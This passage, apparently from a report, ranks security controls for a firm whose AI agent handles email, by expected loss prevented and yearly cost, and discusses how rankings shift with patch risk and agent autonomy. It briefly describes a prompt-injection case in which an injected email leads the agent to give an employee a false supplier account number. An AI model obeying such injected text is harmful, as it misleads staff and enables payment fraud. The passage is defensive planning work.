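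| Rank | Control | Loss addressed | Share prevented | Yearly cost | Net yearly benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Hold payments to new or changed accounts until a second person records a call-back | $80,000 | 80% | $6,000 | $58,000 |
| 2 | Let the agent draft emails to outsiders but not send them | $40,000 | 75% | $4,000 | $26,000 |
| 3 | Patch the most dangerous flaws in internet-facing systems within three days | $50,000 | 50% | $12,000 | $13,000 |
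| 4 | Replace video approval with a hardware key in the payment system | $16,000 | 50% | $3,000 | $5,000 |
| 5 | Log the agent's tool calls and their sources, with alerts for blocked and failed calls | $10,000 | 30% | $2,000 | $1,000 |

The first estimate is based on 40 payments a month at 15 minutes each, and the second on 5,000 drafts a year at a minute each. The payment hold can also catch an attack that the second control misses. If an injected email makes the agent give an employee a false account number for a supplier, there is no outgoing message to check, but the changed account triggers the hold.

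An injection detector just misses the list. If it cost $1,000 and prevented a fifth of the remaining $7,000 in expected losses, it would save a net $400 a year. A deepfake detector for video calls would lose money, because a licence might cost $10,000 and at most $8,000 of expected fraud remains. Sophos' list of seven controls for agents has a similar emphasis. It includes keeping passwords out of the agent's reach and restricting where the agent can send data, but not a scanner for injected text, although Sophos has developed one.

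The second and third controls could easily swap places. Fast patching would move up to second if the yearly chance of an intrusion were 8% instead of 5%, and to first if it were above 14%. A firm that takes 43 days to patch might well face a chance that high.

Changing the agent's job would alter the list more. If the agent had to answer customers by itself, the firm couldn't require a person to send each email, so it would lose the second control and the full $40,000 risk would remain. Fast patching would then be second, and logging would rise to third with a net benefit of $10,000. The hardware key would stay fourth at $5,000, and the injection detector, now worth $4,600, would be fifth.
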